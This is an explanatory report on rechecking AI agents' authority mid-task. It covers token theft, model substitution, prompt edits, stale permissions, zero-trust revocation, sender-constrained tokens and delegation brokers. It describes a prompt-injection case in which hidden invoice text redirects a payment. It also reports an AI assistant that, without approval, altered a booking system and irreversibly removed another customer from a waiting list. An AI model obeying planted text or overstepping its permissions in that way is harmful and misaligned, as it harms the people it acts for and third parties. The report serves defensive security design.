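# Continuous reauthorization for AI agents whose behaviour may change mid-task

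## What can change after an AI agent has been authorized

Continuous reauthorization means deciding repeatedly, during a task, whether the person or program doing it may continue. Security engineers first built it for people. A password typed at nine is poor evidence of who is at the keyboard at eleven, so some systems re-examine the user's device, location and requests throughout a session (part of zero-trust access control). Others compare the user's typing or mouse movements with earlier samples (behavioural biometrics). AI agents present a harder version of the same problem. An organization usually authorizes an agent once, at the start of a task, but the agent's software, its instructions and the world around it can all change during the task.

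Agents now do more work with nobody watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. The median unattended work step stayed near 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of OpenAI Codex users had delegated work that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and ordinary users now let such agents into their desktops, calendars and files. Companies have become warier, but Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, still found that 56% of surveyed firms with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems without human review, or were preparing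 to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier.

### The agent, its harness and its permission

A delegated agent is an AI system that acts through tools on behalf of a person or organization that has granted it limited authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, contrasts agents with ordinary software, in which a click on a button clearly records what the user wanted. An agent has to work out its task and the limits of its permission from a typed sentence, a scanned invoice or a forwarded email thread.

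A language model only produces output, so it can't open a file or move money on its own. The harness is the software around the model that carries out its actions. It sends the model instructions, a list of tools and the record of the task so far. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final message. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* assigns the reasoning to the model and nearly everything else to the harness, including managing permissions and deciding that the loop is over.

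People disagree about what "agent" refers to. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "agent" and "harness" interchangeably. Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026), which introduces a harness for long-running tasks, uses "agent" for the model together with its settings and tools. The definition determines what counts as a change of agent. Replacing the model but keeping the harness changes the agent in Earendil's sense but not in OpenAI's.

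For example, a company's finance manager might authorize an accounts agent at 09:00 to match invoices against orders and delivery records, and to pay suppliers up to $5,000 each until 13:00. The company's identity service issues an access token, a digital credential that the bank's payment service accepts as proof of this permission. The harness holds the token and attaches it to every payment request. The bank therefore receives the token and the request, but no information about the model, the prompt or the invoice behind the request.

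Authentication establishes who is making a request. With a delegated agent, South points out, the agent software has to prove that it is the client it claims to be, and the human user has to log in and specify what they are delegating. Authorization is the decision on whether that agent may take a particular action for that user at that moment. Reauthorization is a new decision, made during the task, on whether the agent may continue and with what powers. It could stop the agent, lower its payment limit, or pause it until the finance manager has reviewed the task. Repeating the authentication is no substitute, because an agent that proved its identity at 09:00 can prove it again at noon even if it has since lost the right to pay someone.

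Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish grants from approvals. A grant, such as the finance manager's 09:00 decision, delegates part of the user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. A $7,000 invoice would need an approval even if the agent had behaved well all morning.

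Many organizations don't give each agent its own identity, which is the starting point for rechecking it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as having their own identities, and another 45.6% ran them on shared keys. If four agents share one key, the bank can't tell which of them is paying, even if it rechecks the key at 11:00.

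### Five changes between 09:00 and 13:00

**A thief uses the token.** At 09:40 an intruder finds the accounts agent's token in a log file and starts sending payment requests from another machine, while the company's own agent keeps matching invoices. An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, so the bank gets valid requests from both. Six security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that such theft is easiest where organizations leave tokens unchanged, share them among agents or protect them poorly. Any restrictions the company wrote into the agent's prompt or harness don't affect the intruder, who is running neither.

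Copying can happen without theft. Otsuka and colleagues note that an operator can run one agent identity as hundreds of simultaneous instances, each presenting the same credential. "The holder is ours" may then be true of many running programs at once, although the finance manager thought they were authorizing only one.

**The provider serves another model.** The harness reaches its model over a network, by name. At 10:15 the provider starts answering with a different model under that name (model substitution), perhaps to save money or as an upgrade. The token, the prompt and the tools stay the same, but the model that reads invoices and picks payments is no longer the one the company tested. The model card, the usual document about a model's identity, is little help. Otsuka and colleagues describe it as a disclosure with no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description.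 A small amount of odd behaviour is also weak evidence of substitution, since the same model can give different outputs for the same input.

**Someone updates the prompt, the tools or the memory.** At 10:50 a developer edits the agent's instructions so that it accepts invoices within 10% of the order price instead of 1%. The model and the credential stay the same, but the agent will now make payments that the finance manager never had in mind. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses in prompts, tool access and credentials, which people can change without changing the model.

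Tools are harder to keep track of than prompts because outsiders often run them. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins forwarding data to an external service while its name and accepted arguments stay the same. An inventory of the agent's tools would show no difference, yet the original grant may not cover the new disclosure. Memory poses a different problem because it changes all the time by design. An agent that notes which supplier sends invoices in euros has altered its own configuration. If any alteration cancelled the grant, the accounts agent would probably be stopped within its first few invoices, so somebody has to decide beforehand which alterations should cancel it.

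At 11:30 the agent opens an invoice containing a line of white text on a white background that tells it to send the payment to a new bank account. This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text planted in a document or other material and follows it as an instruction. It works because the finance manager's instructions and the supplier's document reach the model in the same stream of text. Otsuka and colleagues call the result puppeteering and stress that the credentials remain valid throughout. The token's signature is correct and the model is the right one, even though the agent is following an attacker's instructions.

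Zhou and Zhang attribute the fault to confusing evidence with authority. An invoice may properly influence the agent's decisions by supplying an amount or an order number, but it has no authority to add a payee. The same instruction to add a payee could be legitimate if it came from the finance manager, so the system can't rely on wording alone and has to track where each piece of text came from.

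An agent can depart from its purpose without being attacked. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. Without approval, the assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The credential, the model and the configuration may all have been as the user set them up, but the user had not approved getting a place that way. Cases like this also show why purpose is difficult to check. An agent's conduct can't be compared with its purpose unless someone has stated that purpose, including what the agent must not do to achieve it.

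**The company puts a supplier on hold.** At 12:15 the purchasing department freezes payments to one supplier over a disputed delivery. At 12:20 the agent pays that supplier $3,200. The agent hasn't changed and its token is valid for another forty minutes, but the hold means it should no longer make this payment. This is stale authorization, a permission that was valid when issued but whose basis no longer holds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute this weakness to systems that evaluate permissions once at startup and then keep relying on that "allow" decision.

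This is probably the most ordinary of the five changes, and it becomes more likely the longer a task lasts. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a stock-ordering agent that waits two days for a manager to approve a price and three weeks for the goods to arrive. The supplier can raise the price in between.

Each change gives a different meaning to the question of whether this is still the agent that the company authorized:

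| Question | Change in the accounts example | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Same credential holder? | An intruder uses a copy of the token | The company's agent and the token's validity |
| Same model? | The provider serves another model under the old name | Credential, prompt, tools |
| Same configuration? | A developer edits the prompt, a tool changes its behaviour, or the memory changes | Credential and model |
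| Same purpose? | Hidden text in an invoice redirects a payment | Credential, model, standing instructions and tools |
| Authority still justified? | The company puts a supplier on hold | Everything about the agent |

Otsuka and colleagues divide the subject differently, separating the identities of the model, the configured agent, the particular running process and the delegated grant. These overlap with four of the five questions. The fifth, purpose, is missing from their list. They treat it as an unsolved gap and leave open whether cryptography could ever prove what an agent is trying to do.

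A "no" in the table isn't always a reason to stop. The company might welcome a better model, and would want its developers to be able to fix a bad prompt. A single incident can also change several answers at once. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and so gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments. The configuration has changed and the access no longer serves its original purpose, but the credential is still the agent's own, so the logs look legitimate and detection is delayed.

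### How to count a check's mistakes

Some checks, such as whether a token has expired, give a yes-or-no answer, but checks on behaviour give a score, and someone has to choose the lowest score that passes. Suppose a company collects samples of its agent's normal activity (enrolment) and builds a check that scores later sessions from 0 to 100 for their resemblance to those samples. The company then tests the check on 200 genuine sessions and 200 in which something else was acting under the agent's name.

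| Score needed to pass | Genuine sessions that fail | Impostor sessions that pass | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 5% | 15% |
| 70 | 16 of 200 | 16 of 200 | 8% | 8% |
| 80 | 40 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 20% | 2% |

The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors or unknown models that the check accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine subjects that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal, here 8%. Researchers like it because it summarizes the trade-off in one number.

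That number can mislead anyone who wants to run the check. The company has no reason to choose the threshold where the two error rates are equal. If a false rejection only delays a payment by ten minutes and a false acceptance loses $5,000, the company should prefer the threshold of 80. The check's usefulness also depends on how rare impostors are. If one session in 1,000 is an impostor's, a check with an 8% rate for both errors will reject about 87 genuine sessions for every impostor it catches.

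Continuous checking repeats the same decision, so false rejections add up. The same check run every ten minutes from 09:00 to 13:00 would make 24 decisions, and an 8% false rejection rate per decision would wrongly interrupt an average genuine session about twice. A designer can reduce these interruptions by combining several scores before acting, but this gives an impostor more time.

An error rate also applies only to the question the testers asked, so a check that always identified the model correctly would still let the 12:20 payment through.

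## How zero-trust systems reconsider access during a session

Zero trust is an approach to network security in which a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the company's network. In the older design, a firewall surrounded the network, and anyone who got past it could move around fairly freely. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) compare this to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust shrinks this trusted area by putting a checkpoint close to each resource. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the document as SP 800-207. It is official guidance, not a protocol, so two companies can both follow it and still have systems that can't exchange messages.

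### From request to decision

Suppose that the accounts agent's payments go through a gateway in front of the payment service. At 10:30 the agent tries to pay a supplier $3,200. In the NIST design, this happens:

1. The harness sends the request and its access token to the gateway. The gateway is a policy enforcement point, the component that stands before a resource and lets requests through or blocks them.
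2. The gateway forwards the request to the policy decision point, the component that decides whether to allow it. This has two parts, a policy engine that makes the decision and a policy administrator that carries it out.
3. The policy engine gathers information about the request and applies a rule or formula to it, which Rose and colleagues call the trust algorithm.
4. The engine grants or denies access and logs the result.
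5. The administrator instructs the gateway to open the connection, keep it closed or shut down one that is already open.

The information in step 3 comes from several places. The request shows what the requester wants and which software sent it. A database of accounts supplies the requester's privileges and sometimes its past behaviour, and a database of devices supplies the operating system version, missing patches and location. The resource has its own requirements, such as a second login factor. Outside services report current attacks. A company can use this information as a checklist, where one failure blocks the request, or combine it into a weighted score with a threshold for each resource. A score also allows partial access, such as letting the requester read a file but not change it.

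The company also has to choose whether the algorithm considers past requests. An algorithm that judges each request alone is faster, but it will approve an intruder who stays within the account's permissions. Rose and colleagues prefer one that uses past requests. In their example, an employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day, and the system sends an alert when the number passes 100. A company would have to change that limit for an agent, since an agent clearing a backlog might legitimately open 100 records in a few minutes.

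Company policy determines what triggers a new access decision after the first. Rose and colleagues list the passing of time, a request for a new resource, a change to a resource and unusual activity as possible triggers. The administrator can pause the connection while the system makes the new decision.

### Rechecking the account without re-identifying the user

Under the detailed principles in SP 800-207, a zero-trust system grants access per session, and the check on the requester need only have taken place "sometime recently". Later authentication is "possible" where policy calls for it. Many people think zero trust means identifying the user afresh at every moment, partly because the introduction to SP 800-207 refers to "continually authenticating" each access request. In NIST's later practice guide, *Architecture and Builds*, the policy engine evaluates every request for a resource,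 but even a thorough evaluation can take place without new evidence of who sent the request.

Between logins, a zero-trust system mostly re-evaluates the account, the device and the context. It can detect that an administrator has disabled the account, that the laptop lacks a security patch or that the request comes from an unfamiliar country. If a colleague sits down at an unlocked laptop and does ordinary work, these checks give the same results as before. The results also stay the same when the accounts agent's provider starts serving another model at 10:15, because the account is still active, the server that runs the harness is still patched and the network address is still familiar.

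Rose and colleagues use the term "subject" for a requester, which covers applications as well as people. But in 2020 they called it "an open issue" how AI and other software agents that help run a zero-trust system should authenticate themselves. They also warned that an attacker might trick such an agent into doing something the attacker wasn't authorized to do. Their warning concerned agents that administer security systems, but the hidden text in the 11:30 invoice exploits the same weakness.

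### Two ways to end access early

A decision to withdraw access has no effect until it reaches the service the agent is using. Many access tokens contain their own permissions and expiry time, signed by the issuer. The service checks the signature without contacting the issuer, which is fast but means it receives no updates after the token is issued. Microsoft gives the example of Azure DevOps, its service for software teams. Without an additional mechanism, Azure DevOps may take up to an hour to respond when a company deletes a user's account, because the user's token remains valid until it expires.

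A service could check every token it receives with the issuer, but Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, doesn't offer this. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the security firm ERNW, Microsoft's reason is that an extra exchange for every request would add too much overhead and wouldn't scale. The remaining options are shorter-lived tokens and events that the issuer pushes to the service.

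If the accounts agent's access token lasts five minutes, its harness must request a new one 48 times between 09:00 and 13:00, and the identity service can refuse each time. The harness usually makes these requests with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain access tokens. If the identity service checks only that the refresh token is valid, it will keep issuing access tokens to an agent whose model or instructions have changed, or to a thief who has copied the refresh token.

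Microsoft experimented with shorter token lifetimes and found that they made applications less reliable and more irritating to use "without eliminating risks". South points out in a white paper that a long task may outlive its first access token, so a developer has to design renewals that keep the agent working without giving it more access than it needs. South also calls for a way to revoke an agent's credentials promptly, which short-lived tokens only approximate.

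With pushed events, the identity service instead sends a message to the services that accept its tokens as soon as it learns of a relevant change. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* reports that the foundation's standards for this have been approved as Final Specifications. The Shared Signals Framework covers how one system delivers security events to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events that concern a session.

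Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight types of event. A sender can report that it has:

- revoked a session, started one or seen one in use
- recorded a change to a credential, such as a new password or a deleted certificate
- seen the user switch to a stronger or weaker way of logging in
- found that a device has started or stopped complying with company rules
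- changed a statement inside a token, such as the holder's role
- raised or lowered its estimate of the risk from a user, device or other subject

The receiving service can then reduce or end access. The standard mentions "human or robotic users", so it isn't limited to people. But none of the eight types is specifically for a new model, an edited prompt or a changed set of tools.

Two products can follow a standard with many optional parts and still not work together. The OpenID Foundation is therefore writing a list of minimum features, the *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026). Its July draft covers session revocation, credential changes and device compliance, but not changes in risk or token contents, which would be more useful for agents. In September the working group agreed to correct the draft and restart the review, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed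 OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

### Microsoft's product and its delays

Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation, a product based on CAEP, is the best documented example of pushed events in use. If an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra ID sends an event to services such as Exchange (email) and SharePoint (files). The next time the user's application presents its token, the service rejects the token even though it hasn't expired. The application then returns to Entra ID, which re-evaluates its conditions and asks the user to log in again, but an unattended agent has no user present to do so.

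Microsoft lists five critical events for user accounts: the account is deleted or disabled, its password changes, multifactor authentication is turned on, an administrator revokes all refresh tokens, or the user is found to be at high risk. Microsoft aims to respond almost immediately but warns that an event may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Rules about network addresses take effect at once because the service can check the address directly. Changes to access policies or a user's group memberships may take up to a day, although Microsoft has cut the delay to two hours for some policy updates. An administrator can apply these changes sooner by revoking the user's sessions.

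Insinuator tested four services three times for each event, sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams usually cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset, and Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft's cloud data, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Network rules took effect without measurable delay in every test. Three runs per event are too few for precise figures, but they suggest that 15 minutes is a cautious upper limit rather than the usual delay.

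Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Of 740 Microsoft services whose tokens the testers could read, only 33 supported the feature. The testers found no sign of support in Azure Resource Manager, through which customers create and delete cloud servers, or in Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys. Outside companies can't build the feature into their own services because Microsoft provides no public interface for it. The bank in the accounts example would have to wait for the token to expire, unless the company bought a separate Microsoft network product to sit in between.

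Microsoft also lets tokens last up to 28 hours under Continuous Access Evaluation, while an ordinary Entra ID token lasts about an hour, or 60 to 90 minutes by Insinuator's account. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) confirmed in September that Microsoft's documentation still gives the 28-hour limit. Microsoft's reasoning is that events now end access, as expiry used to. That is sound when an event occurs and arrives, but a theft that nobody notices causes no event. Only 7 of the 33 services in Insinuator's sample issued the longer tokens, and a company can restore the usual length by setting a sign-in frequency.

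Clients also get event-responsive tokens only if they request them, so a thief with a stolen refresh token would request an ordinary token instead. Binding the refresh token to a particular device prevents this.

The closest match for agents is a much narrower version of the feature for software accounts. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph and responds to three revocation events: the account is disabled, deleted, or rated high risk by Microsoft's risk detection. It can also enforce location rules. It doesn't cover agents that use managed identities, which are accounts that Azure creates and maintains for software running on its servers.

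### What an agent can do before access ends

People do a limited amount of harm in 15 minutes because they read and type slowly. Suppose an agent makes one tool call every two seconds. The number of further calls it can make is the delay in seconds divided by two:

| Delay | Where it arises | Further tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10–40 seconds | Most SharePoint and Teams revocations in Insinuator's tests | 5–20 |
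| 5 minutes | Slow Exchange revocations in the same tests, or a five-minute token with no pushed events | 150 |
| 15 minutes | Microsoft's documented upper limit for critical events | 450 |
| 1 hour | Microsoft's default token with no pushed events | 1,800 |
| 24 hours | Microsoft's documented upper limit for policy and group changes | 43,200 |
| 28 hours | Microsoft's longest token, if no event occurs | 50,400 |

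These are worst cases. If the company cancels a permission at a random moment during a five-minute token's life, the agent has an average of two and a half minutes left, enough for 75 calls. Most calls also do no damage. If one call in thirty is a payment at the accounts agent's $5,000 limit, a 15-minute delay exposes $75,000 and a five-minute delay exposes $25,000.

Pushed events often arrive far sooner than their upper limit, whereas a short token always stays valid until it expires, so the advantage of short tokens is smaller than the comparison seems to suggest. A company can use both, so that an event usually ends access early and a five-minute token caps the exposure if the event gets lost. For a payment agent, this combination seems clearly better than relying on events with a 28-hour token.

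Neither method starts to work until somebody knows that something is wrong. If the intruder who took the token at 09:40 goes unnoticed until 11:00, he can make 2,400 calls before the identity service sends its first event. Cutting the delivery time from 15 minutes to 40 seconds would only reduce his total from 2,850 calls to 2,420, so for thefts like this one the money would probably be better spent on detecting them sooner.

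Stopping an agent by mistake also takes time to undo, and these delays accumulate in an organization with many agents. Microsoft warns that when an administrator re-enables a user right after disabling the account, SharePoint and Teams typically take another 15 minutes to recognize the account as enabled, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

### Proposals for agents

Official work on agent identity is still at the consultation stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how zero-trust principles could apply to agents and whether authorization policies can change when an agent's context does, for example when it gains new tools partway through a task. They don't recommend any answers. The planned project covers agents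 inside an organization and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Its list of standards to consider includes SP 800-207 and OAuth, the usual standard for issuing access tokens, but not Shared Signals or CAEP.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By November the NCCoE had released a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting feedback. It had not published a practice guide. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

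Companies that responded to a separate NIST request about agent security were more specific. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those that wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. The respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

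*Back to the Future*, a blog post NIST published in August 2026, argues that early deployments are repeating old mistakes, such as giving an agent a key that never expires or a person's own login. An agent that exists for ten minutes should have a credential that lasts about as long. The post recommends tokens with narrow permissions that work at only one service, and sender-constrained tokens, which work only for the holder of a particular cryptographic key. It also cautions against asking a person to approve every change. People who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading, as some already do when attackers flood their phones with login prompts.

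In the OpenID Foundation's white paper of October 2025, South considers OAuth adequate where one organization controls both the agent and its tools and the user is present. It becomes less adequate when the agent crosses between organizations or continues after the user has left, as the accounts agent does. South also notes the lack of an automated way to check that an agent's actions still serve the task, which faster revocation wouldn't provide. Although it comes from a standards body, the paper is an agenda for future standards and not a standard itself.

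The network company Cloudflare has published the most detailed design. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock argues that zero trust developed around a person working at a device at human speed, and that an agent can copy a table to an outside address before controls designed for people react. The design gives each task a credential that expires when the task ends, and checks each action against the task's permissions. When the harness renews the credential, the system rechecks the task's original limits, which renewal can't widen. The design is a vendor's reference architecture, not a standard, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network services it calls for.

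The most interesting feature of Silverlock's design is that it avoids the delivery delay. Silverlock describes a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night. Once the agent has read protected data, it should lose its connections to the processor and to vendor support and keep only the approved finance channel. The system holds back the protected data until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restriction. If one fails to respond, the agent doesn't get the data. The agent may have to wait, but it has no 15-minute window in which to send the ledger elsewhere. The mechanism only handles events the company has listed in advance, on routes the enforcement points control. Access decisions depend on the agent's identity, its task and the resources the task has touched, so a change of model would not affect them.

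### Which of the five changes would these signals notice?

Token theft is the change that zero trust is best prepared for. If an intruder sends requests from outside the company's permitted address range, a network rule can block the first one. A CAEP report that a session is in use can also include a fingerprint of the client software, and the fingerprint of the intruder's script may not match that of the agent's harness. But Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with valid credentials may still access anything the account can. The network rule is also much less useful if the company's agent runs behind a cloud provider's shared addresses, because other customers' requests come from the same addresses.

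A model substitution would pass unnoticed, because the device checks cover only the machine that runs the harness.

Zero-trust systems already check whether a device runs approved software, and a company could add the agent's instruction file to that check. The check would then detect the prompt edit at 10:50, but not necessarily that the new 10% tolerance matters. A tool run by an outside company can change its behaviour without altering any file on the machines being checked, so the check could miss that change.

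The hidden text in the invoice wouldn't trigger any of the account or device signals. An algorithm that compares payments with past ones might flag the new bank account, but suppliers do sometimes change banks. The system could detect only that the payment was unusual, so a person would have to find out why.

Pushed events can catch stale authorization when an account changes, because the identity service reports changes to permissions. But the supplier hold is recorded in the purchasing department's system, and neither the identity service nor the bank receives it unless somebody connects them to that system. A similar problem arises if the finance manager leaves the company at noon. If the agent works under the manager's account, deleting that account produces an event that can stop the agent. If the agent has its own account, as NIST recommends, the event applies to the manager and the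 agent keeps working, unless the company has recorded whose authority the agent depends on.

To cover the remaining changes, an agent's operator would have to send a new signal reporting what is running now. The report would need to identify the running copy, the model and its version, the tools, and the grant that the agent is acting under. It could also include a hash of the instructions (a short code, computed from their text, that changes if anyone edits them). CAEP could probably carry such a report. If the company had put the hash in the token at 09:00, a "token claims change" event could deliver the new value at 10:50. A "risk level change" event can concern any kind of subject, but it reports only low, medium or high risk and an optional reason. The sender and receiver would have to agree on what the new fields meant, because the standard doesn't define them.

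The model shouldn't write the change report. Silverlock notes that an attacker who can influence a model's actions through planted text can also influence its account of them. The harness can supply the instructions and tools, but only the provider knows for certain which model answered, so a full report would need information from both. And since someone who steals a token isn't running the harness, the bank can't assume that nothing has changed just because it hasn't received a change report. It would have to require a recent report with the payment request, signed with a key the thief doesn't have.

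## Tying a credential to the software that is running

An ordinary access token is called a bearer token because it works for whoever holds it. In August 2025, attackers stole a collection of these tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, so the tokens gave access to those companies' data.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, which held its code, from March to June 2025, and then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data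 for passwords and cloud keys that might open further systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

Larsen and colleagues report no flaw in Salesforce's platform. The intruder didn't need one, because Salesforce answered requests that carried valid tokens. However, Clari/Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of network addresses, so they should suspect any authenticated connection from elsewhere. Of the 20 malicious addresses that Google published, 18 were exits from Tor, an anonymizing network. A rule limiting the tokens to Drift's own addresses would probably have stopped those requests, but not requests sent from inside Drift's cloud environment, which the intruder had also entered.

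### Tokens that work only with a key

A sender-constrained token removes the need to guess from addresses. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define one way to make such a token. For the accounts agent it would work as follows:

1. The harness creates two matching keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can show to anyone.
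2. The harness signs its request for an access token with the private key. The identity service ties the new token to the public key.
3. For every payment request, the harness signs a fresh proof. This contains the request's web address and type, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The bank checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token, and that the proof fits this request. If either check fails, the bank refuses.

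DPoP rechecks the credential holder at every request. The intruder who copied the token at 09:40 has no private key, so the bank refuses the intruder's first request, even if the identity service has sent no event and nobody has noticed the theft.

The harness's signed proof covers the address and type of a request but not its contents, so the connection's ordinary encryption (TLS) has to protect details such as the amount and the payee. Malicious code running inside the client can also use the key without copying it, and Fett and colleagues see little defence against that except keeping such code out. The code could also sign proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable value that the service has just issued.

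*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, gets a similar result from the connection itself. On an ordinary secure website, only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client presents one too and proves when the connection opens that it holds the matching private key. The identity service ties the token to a hash of the client's certificate, and the bank checks that hash against the certificate presented on the connection. The bank doesn't need to know who issued the certificate, because it only checks that the same key holder has come back. Large services often end the encrypted connection at a separate machine in front of the application, and the standard doesn't define how that machine should pass the certificate details on safely.

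It isn't clear that either method would have protected Drift's customers. Stolen tokens become useless only if the private keys can't leave the machine. If Drift had kept its keys in ordinary files beside the tokens, the intruder could have taken both.

### Giving the harness an identity

A key shows that the sender is the same as before, but not what software the sender is running. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving programs verifiable identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes two checks. First, a helper program on each machine proves which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, for example, it sends an identity document that the SPIRE server confirms with Amazon. Then, when the accounts agent's harness requests an identity, the helper gets details about the calling process from the operating system, such as which user account it runs under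 and where its program file is stored. If these match what an administrator registered, the harness receives a certificate.

The harness can then prove its identity without a password in a configuration file. SPIRE also replaces keys and certificates automatically, and an earlier edition of SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives a default certificate lifetime of one hour. Campbell and colleagues note that a token tied to a certificate stops working when the client changes the certificate. So with hourly certificates and mutual TLS, the accounts agent would need at least three replacement tokens between 09:00 and 13:00.

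The registered properties are external features of the program, such as the user account it runs under and the location it runs from. These stay the same when the developer edits the prompt at 10:50, so the harness still qualifies for its certificate. Twenty copies started the same way would also qualify. SPIRE also has no information about the model unless the company runs the model on its own machines.

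### Passing on less authority

Agents often hand part of a task to another agent. Suppose the accounts agent asks a sub-agent to read one supplier's delivery records. If the accounts agent passes on its own token, the sub-agent can also make payments. Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuit, let any holder add restrictions but let nobody remove them. The accounts agent could add "read only", "this supplier" and "until 11:00" before passing the token on, and an attacker who took over the sub-agent couldn't remove them.

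Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, combined narrowing with the other methods and then attacked the result. They assume the worst about the model, namely that an attacker controls everything it outputs. They trust the identity service, the enforcement points and the cryptography. They consider four threats:

| Threat | In the accounts example |
|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Hidden text leads the agent to misuse a permission it really has |
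| Token theft | An intruder uses a copied token from another machine |
| Privilege escalation | Hidden text leads the agent to request wider permissions or use a tool outside its task |
| Compromised sub-agent | The sub-agent that reads delivery records tries to make a payment |

From these they derive eight requirements. A service should be able to trace authority back to a human's grant, and each handover should only narrow that authority. Tokens should be sender-constrained and short-lived, keys should rotate, and revocation should reach the enforcement points promptly. The system needs a log that reveals tampering. Software outside the model must decide what to allow, since a hijacked model would approve the attacker's request.

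Dantuluri and Sundi compared this list with four popular ways of building or connecting agents. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default, though none is presented as an authorization system. MCP did better because its tokens are short-lived and each is restricted to one server, but it doesn't narrow authority at each handover. The paper's two tables differ on whether MCP partly covers key rotation, revocation and logging, so its exact score is uncertain.

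Their own system is an authorization broker, written in about 160 lines of Python, that sits between agents and tools. At each handover, the broker issues a new short-lived token, narrowed to the subtask and tied to the receiving agent's SPIFFE-style identity. It signs the token with a secret, so removing a restriction or changing the named holder invalidates the signature. At each tool call, it checks the signature, the holder, the restrictions and whether the token has been revoked.

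The broker blocked all four threats, whereas a typical set-up with one broad bearer token failed against all four. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design:

- forging a token from scratch, or with a guessed secret
- removing a restriction, or loosening one
- tying a stolen token to a new holder, or replaying it unchanged
- adding a malformed restriction, in the hope that the broker would ignore it
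- asking for wider permissions when exchanging a token
- delegating a token that the attacker doesn't hold
- using a token descended from a revoked one, or an expired one

The broker then accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. The 11 designed attacks are better evidence, because random guesses at a well-made signature should almost never succeed.

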